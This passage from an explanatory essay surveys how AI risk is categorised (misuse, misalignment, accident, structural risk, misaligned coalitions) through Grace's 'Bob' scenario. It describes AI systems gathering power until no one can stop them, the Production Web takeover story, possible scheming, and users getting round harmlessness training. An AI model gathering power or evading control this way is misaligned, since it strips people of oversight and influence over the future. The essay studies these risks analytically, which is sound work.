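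In Davidson's numerical version of Bob's trade, each group might accept a 5% rise in its relative status over the next 20 years in return for a 1% higher probability of doom afterwards. Davidson doubts that most people would agree to this, because they would expect to live a long time and have a lot to lose. The scenario seemed coherent to Davidson and more convincing than expected, but still unlikely. Like Grace's scenario, it also includes misalignment.

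With aligned AI, indifference to the future might do less damage. A commenter in the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* quoted Christiano's argument about this. Suppose unaligned AI systems hold 1% of the world's resources and spend all of it on gaining long-term influence, while humans hold 99% and spend a tenth of theirs on this. The AI systems would end up with about 9% of the influence, which is much more than their original share but still a small minority. People like Bob would give up much of their share of the future, but people who cared about the future could use their own AI systems to keep their share. This assumes that the patient people have AI systems that work for them, and that a careless majority can't ruin the future for everyone.

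### Whether people would notice in time

Davidson suggests that society could leave much of this problem until later, because a gradual loss of influence would give people time to understand it and aligned AI could help them respond. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) predicts instead that governments will keep rushing to deal with visible emergencies while human influence slowly erodes. Under the proposal for token taxes, legislators would act early for a similar reason, since governments may have little incentive to pass such a law once they no longer depend on their citizens.

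The erosion might also begin before AI can replace people outright. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Anthropic's study of Claude conversations, argues that people will probably compete first with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but reflect human values less well, important work could drift away from those values while humans still have jobs. Two of the paper's four authors also wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. In the Claude data, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, at least among those that users chose to rate. The researchers can't say why, and the data don't show whether human-AI teams outcompete anyone.

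Even heavy dependence on AI need not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Bob expects the process to take several hundred years, which leaves many opportunities to reverse it.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks people would use those opportunities. Jedlička complains that *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios include feedback that worsens the problem but none that slows it down. In these scenarios, people are onlookers, although new technology has often provoked organised resistance. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike partly for rules on AI use.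 Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. The looms and threshing machines spread anyway, so these examples are better evidence that people would fight over AI than that they would succeed.

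## Later proposals to keep, mend or drop the categories

Since 2020, several other writers have tried to improve the usual categories, though none is known to draw on Grace's post. Bob's case is a good test of their proposals because he foresees the disaster and profits from it without exactly wanting it.

### Trading risk for personal benefit

The AI researcher David Krueger comes closest to Grace's complaint. *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023) objects to dividing existential risks, such as human extinction, into accidents (which include misalignment) and misuse. Krueger thinks "accident" makes a disaster sound unpredictable and excuses people who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests a villain who set out to destroy the world, which almost nobody wants to do. In Krueger's view, most people are just "somewhat selfish" and would accept some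 risk of extinction for a large personal benefit.

This description nearly fits Bob. Ordinary selfishness could be enough, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an AI system makes its owner rich but raises the probability of human extinction by one in a million. The owner's risk of death rises by one in a million, which many people would accept for much less than a fortune. But with 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 8,000, and nearly all of that expected harm is to other people.

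Krueger expects companies to deploy AI recklessly unless regulation stops them, but gives no evidence of how much risk people would knowingly accept. Davidson considered a similar trade and doubted that most people would agree to it.

Several people who replied to Krueger defended the word "accident". Rohin Shah, later the lead author of Google DeepMind's four-area scheme, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" sounded more like an excuse, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger called this a good point but worried that "accident" would make people think developers only needed to be more careful, when incentives would keep pushing them to be less careful.

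Calling Bob's case "structural" or an "accident" would mislead people in the way that each word's critic feared. If the problem is called structural, Bob can say that any other owner would have bought the system, and if it is called an accident, attention shifts to the system's makers, although their customers were happy to buy it as it was.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that people need some way to distinguish a catastrophe in which an AGI kills everyone against the wishes of those who turned it on from one that they wanted. Byrnes wrote that newcomers tend to assume the second, even after repeated explanations. Byrnes would therefore use "accident" for any disaster that results from an AGI doing things its designers never wanted, however reckless they were. Bob's disaster would then presumably be an accident whatever he suspected, because he only bought the system.

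Another commenter, Rob Bensinger, proposed a rule for mixed cases. If somebody tries to become a dictator but fails to align the AI, the disaster counts as an accident, because what people want from an AI doesn't matter if they can't get the AI to do it. This reasoning doesn't carry over well to Bob, because he gets the thriving business he paid for, and the systems spread because of the desire for such a business.

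Byrnes and Krueger did agree that accident versus misuse is a poor dichotomy for AGI. Byrnes imagined a war in which generals on both sides tell their AGIs to win, and humanity dies in the crossfire. The AGIs do what the generals asked, so this is not an accident in Byrnes's sense, but neither side has to be a bad actor.

They still disagreed about intentions. Krueger thought it would be odd to say that the designers in this example intended human extinction, and suggested treating intentions as "incomplete specifications". Byrnes accepted that some cases are unclear but regarded them as edge cases. Much of the dispute over the categories depends on how common such cases are. The distinction between intended and unintended harm works well enough if disasters like Bob's are rare, but it works badly in the cases that matter most if Grace is right that such disasters are a natural way to lose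 the future.

### Degrees of blame and kinds of cause

One commenter suggested replacing "accident" with "gross negligence" or "recklessness". Bensinger replied that a researcher who doesn't feel reckless at work would think the warning was about somebody else. Bob probably wouldn't feel reckless buying business software either.

A commenter on Clarke and Whittlestone's *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, which Krueger recommends as an introduction, listed a finer scale of legal blame. It runs from intent through recklessness and negligence to accident, much like the grades in the Model Penal Code.

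Such a scale can account for Bob's recklessness, but it grades only one person at a time. Thousands of reckless owners can together produce an outcome that none of them could have caused or prevented alone. Clarke and Whittlestone's post is more useful here because it describes scenarios in which competent people with no ill will gradually hand control to AI systems as the only way to stay competitive. Like Zwetsloot and Dafoe, they treat structural risk as a perspective. On this view, asking what share of AI risk is structural makes little sense unless somebody first defines a category. Krueger's claim that the "large majority" of existential risk from AI is structural needs such a definition.

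Clarke later put the idea more simply in reply to a comment on the post, saying that things go wrong because of malintent, incompetence or incentives, and often because of all three. Clarke saw little point in deciding which was "mostly" to blame and naming the risk after it.

Incentives explain most of what Bob does. The makers and legislators may have been incompetent, and nobody had to be malicious. But incentives, incompetence and malice all describe people, so they can account for the AI systems' strange goals only indirectly, perhaps as the result of incompetent design. If the makers knew about the goals and sold the systems anyway, incentives explain that too.

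### Humans and AI systems as one coalition

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, wants to drop the two categories in Grace's title. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a short talk based on research at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) argued that the distinction between misuse and misalignment will matter less as AI systems become agents. A person who wants to misuse an agent will tell it to do something by itself, and from then on events will look much as they would if the AI had chosen the goal. Only the first step differs, and Ngo doubts that people should classify threats by it.

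Part of Ngo's argument is technical. A company that fears misuse has to monitor its users, and one that fears misalignment has to monitor its AI systems, but the two kinds of monitoring can share much of their infrastructure. Ngo gives several analogies like this but doesn't measure how far they hold. Google DeepMind's scheme separates the two areas because a bad human and a bad AI call for different defences. Both views are probably partly right. Checking customers' identities might stop a terrorist, for example, but it does nothing about an AI system's own goals.

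On governance, Ngo thinks the size of a threat's source often matters more than whether a human or an AI leads it. For example, terrorists and governments might both use AI to develop biological weapons. Releasing a powerful model openly could help the terrorists, but a government would have such AI anyway, so the release might mainly help people defend themselves against that government. A misaligned AI on one remote server is also a very different problem from one that a major military has deployed widely.

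Ngo therefore proposes the term "misaligned coalitions" for groups of humans and AI systems "attempting to grab power in illegitimate ways". Examples include terrorist groups and law-breaking corporations. Outsiders usually don't need to know whether the humans or the AI systems are in charge, and the members themselves may not know.

This avoids Grace's puzzle about whose values an outcome came from, since Bob and his AI can belong to one coalition. But the two don't clearly meet the definition. Bob breaks no rule and seeks no power beyond a successful business. His AI does gather power, but it might do so through legal deals until nobody can stop it.

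Whether Bob's coalition qualifies depends on the meaning of "illegitimate", which Ngo doesn't define. If it means breaking the law, the coalition may never qualify. If it means taking something from future people without their consent, Bob qualifies, but so do many businesses that burn fossil fuels.

### A reason to keep two categories

Merging the categories has a drawback if measures against one danger increase the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think many alignment techniques increase the risk of misuse. They argue that a person can't carry out a long plan with an AGI that doesn't reliably follow instructions, and that alignment makes the system predictable and useful, including to people with terrible plans.

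They give the example of training on human ratings, which developers use to make language models helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make a model a better assistant for everyone, including malicious users. Harmlessness training makes the model less useful for malicious purposes, but users often find ways around it, and people who can retrain the model can undo it cheaply. Developers can also use the same techniques to make the model pursue their own harmful goals.

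Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the matter "necessarily speculative" because they are reasoning from today's language models to AGI. But if they are right, a single heading such as "misaligned coalitions" could hide a choice between two dangers.

They also use "misuse" in a way that doesn't require malice. It covers cases where an AI system is aligned with some group of people and nothing limits how badly it may treat the interests of everyone else. They think most cases in which outsiders' interests get no weight will lead to misuse. If Bob had bought a system that served him faithfully and ignored everyone born after his death, he could be a misuser by this standard without wishing anybody harm. Aligning the system with everyone who matters morally would remove the problem in principle, but companies have strong incentives to favour themselves and their customers.

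Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish static from dynamic alignment. A statically aligned system has goals that match its operator's current ones, while a dynamically aligned system's goals change as the operator's do. A statically aligned system might go on building 21st-century businesses long after Bob's heirs had lost interest in them, whereas a dynamically aligned one would stop when they told it to. But dynamic alignment also gives an ill-intentioned operator more opportunities for misuse, because the operator can keep redirecting the system.

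Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung keep both categories but don't try to fit every danger into them. For example, they trace a gradual AI takeover to competition and failures of coordination. They also think social measures often reduce both misuse and misalignment. Their examples include slowing the race between developers, requiring outside risk assessments before release and clarifying who is liable for harm. Liability is the most relevant to Bob, because it could make him or his supplier pay for damage to others. But courts would struggle to put a price on damage that might appear several centuries later.

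### Many people and no single culprit

In *TASRA*, the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell (2023) start from who is accountable. They ask whose actions led to a risk, whether those people acted as one and whether they acted deliberately, and use the answers to sort harms to society into six types. The method comes from safety engineering, where a tree of questions gives every possible failure a place. Critch and Russell admit that completeness alone is worth little, since a scheme that asked whether the day of the month was a prime number would also have a place for everything.

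Bob's disaster belongs to their first type, diffusion of responsibility, in which no one is primarily responsible for creating or deploying the harmful process. A real example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and cut the value of the US stock market by more than $1 trillion in minutes. People stepped in and reversed the damage.

Critch and Russell's fictional example, the Production Web, closely resembles Grace's story. Companies adopt AI assistants that recommend more profitable decisions, and managers gradually automate their own jobs. Firms that insist on keeping human workers fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, until as a group they need nothing from other companies. People live better at first, but the companies later use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

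The systems in the Production Web learn their goals by imitating business leaders, so they pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status. These goals are less strange than those of Bob's systems, but the result is about as bad. The people in the story are also more innocent than Bob. Even worried board members can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it, and by the time they find out, everyone depends on the companies for survival.

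Grace's story fits the first type better than the fourth, willful indifference, because the business-strategy systems have many makers and many buyers. Bob's attitude is closer to willful indifference, but that type concerns the creators of a technology, such as a company that keeps a harmful product because it is profitable. The story would fit the fourth type if one company had made all the systems and ignored the danger.

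For this type, Critch and Russell recommend regulating algorithms much as governments regulate food and drugs. They also want at least one institution to monitor how AI systems interact across the world economy and check whether people can still shut them down or redirect them. A regulator could do this without first deciding how much Bob is to blame.

Critch and Russell ask who caused the harm. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), the philosopher Travis LaCroix also asks whom the system was supposed to serve. LaCroix borrows a framework from economics in which a "principal" delegates work to an "agent" who may have other goals or know things the principal doesn't. In this framework, misalignment can arise in three ways, which can occur together.

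| Source of misalignment | What goes wrong | In Bob's case |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | The system pursues a poor substitute for the real goal | Businesses succeed in name only |
| Information | People can't properly observe or check the system | Bob may not see what the system does, but he suspects where it leads |
| Principals | The system serves some people at the expense of others | Bob gains and future people lose |

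The last row covers the people Grace's three labels leave out. LaCroix distinguishes a system's shareholders, who include its makers and users, from its stakeholders, the people it affects. A system can be aligned for one group and misaligned for the other. LaCroix therefore thinks it is a mistake to ask whether a system is aligned without also asking for whom, how well, and what is given up to align it.

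This makes misalignment a very broad category that includes misuse, since a fraudster's obedient AI is misaligned with the fraud's victims. People would need another term for the narrower problem of getting an AI system to do what its operator wants. LaCroix accepts the breadth because the paper's main claim is that alignment is a problem of governance, and that affected communities should be able to contest how others design and use AI. People born centuries after Bob's purchase can't contest it, so somebody alive at the time would have to represent them.

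The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works at Harvard and OpenAI, keeps misuse and misalignment as two of five overlapping families of bad scenarios in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). The others are a concentration of power in a few people's hands, a shift of global power towards authoritarian countries, and a "hot mess" in which many problems combine and nobody can point to one cause. Barak guesses that if the arrival of AGI goes badly, it will be a hot mess.

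Bob's disaster in Grace's story has no single culprit, but it isn't very messy. People make the same kind of purchase again and again, while Barak's example involves job losses, a terrorist attack, secret government AI projects and a temptation to strike first. In Bob's case, a regulator would know which transaction to tax or ban, whereas a hot mess is unpredictable by definition.

Barak separates the scenarios partly because a remedy for one can worsen another. For instance, restricting access to the best models may prevent some misuse, but it also concentrates power among those who still have access.

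Barak's view of current AI also bears on how realistic Bob's systems are. Barak thinks today's models have only "bounded misalignment". They may follow the letter of an instruction and miss its spirit, but they don't generally pretend to do one task while pursuing an unrelated long-term goal. If this continues, people can have AI systems monitor each other without much fear that the systems will conspire. Barak doesn't rule out that more capable models will scheme.

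Bob's systems don't need a completely unrelated goal to be dangerous, however. Making a business succeed in name is a distorted version of what he asked for, much like the failures Barak describes in current models. Bob's systems are so dangerous because they pursue this goal for centuries and gather power to achieve it. Barak agrees that even bounded misalignment could be extremely harmful when the stakes are high.

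### Counting causes

The AI Risk Repository shows how common each kind of explanation is. For its latest version, from March 2026, Slattery and colleagues classified 1,480 entries by cause and intent.

| | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|
| **Cause** | |
| An AI system's decision or action | 42% |
| A human's decision or action | 38% |
| Human-AI interaction, or unclear | 21% |
| **Intent** | |
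| Intentional | 35% |
| Unintentional | 35% |
| Not clearly specified | About 30% |

Slattery and colleagues call a risk intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. This is looser than Grace's "wanted", so if Bob's suspicion amounts to an expectation, his disaster counts as intentional even though he didn't want it.

The shares are based on the number of entries, not on how likely or severe the risks are. A danger that ten documents describe can count ten times, and an entry on a minor nuisance counts as much as one on human extinction. Slattery and colleagues also haven't tested whether outsiders would classify new risks the same way.

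Their second classification groups risks by type of harm, and a risk can belong to several groups. Bob's disaster could come under AI systems pursuing their own goals, people losing control over decisions, and competition that encourages unsafe use. It could also be a multi-agent risk, which arises when several AI systems interact. Only 7% of the 74 source documents cover such risks.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) added nine new schemes. One, by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, stays close to the familiar list, with misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks. Another, by Chin, describes catastrophic risks by seven attributes, including intent, competency and the entity involved, and applies them to dangers including the gradual loss of control. Attributes like these could let people describe what Bob, the makers and the AI systems each contributed without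 first choosing one name for the whole disaster.
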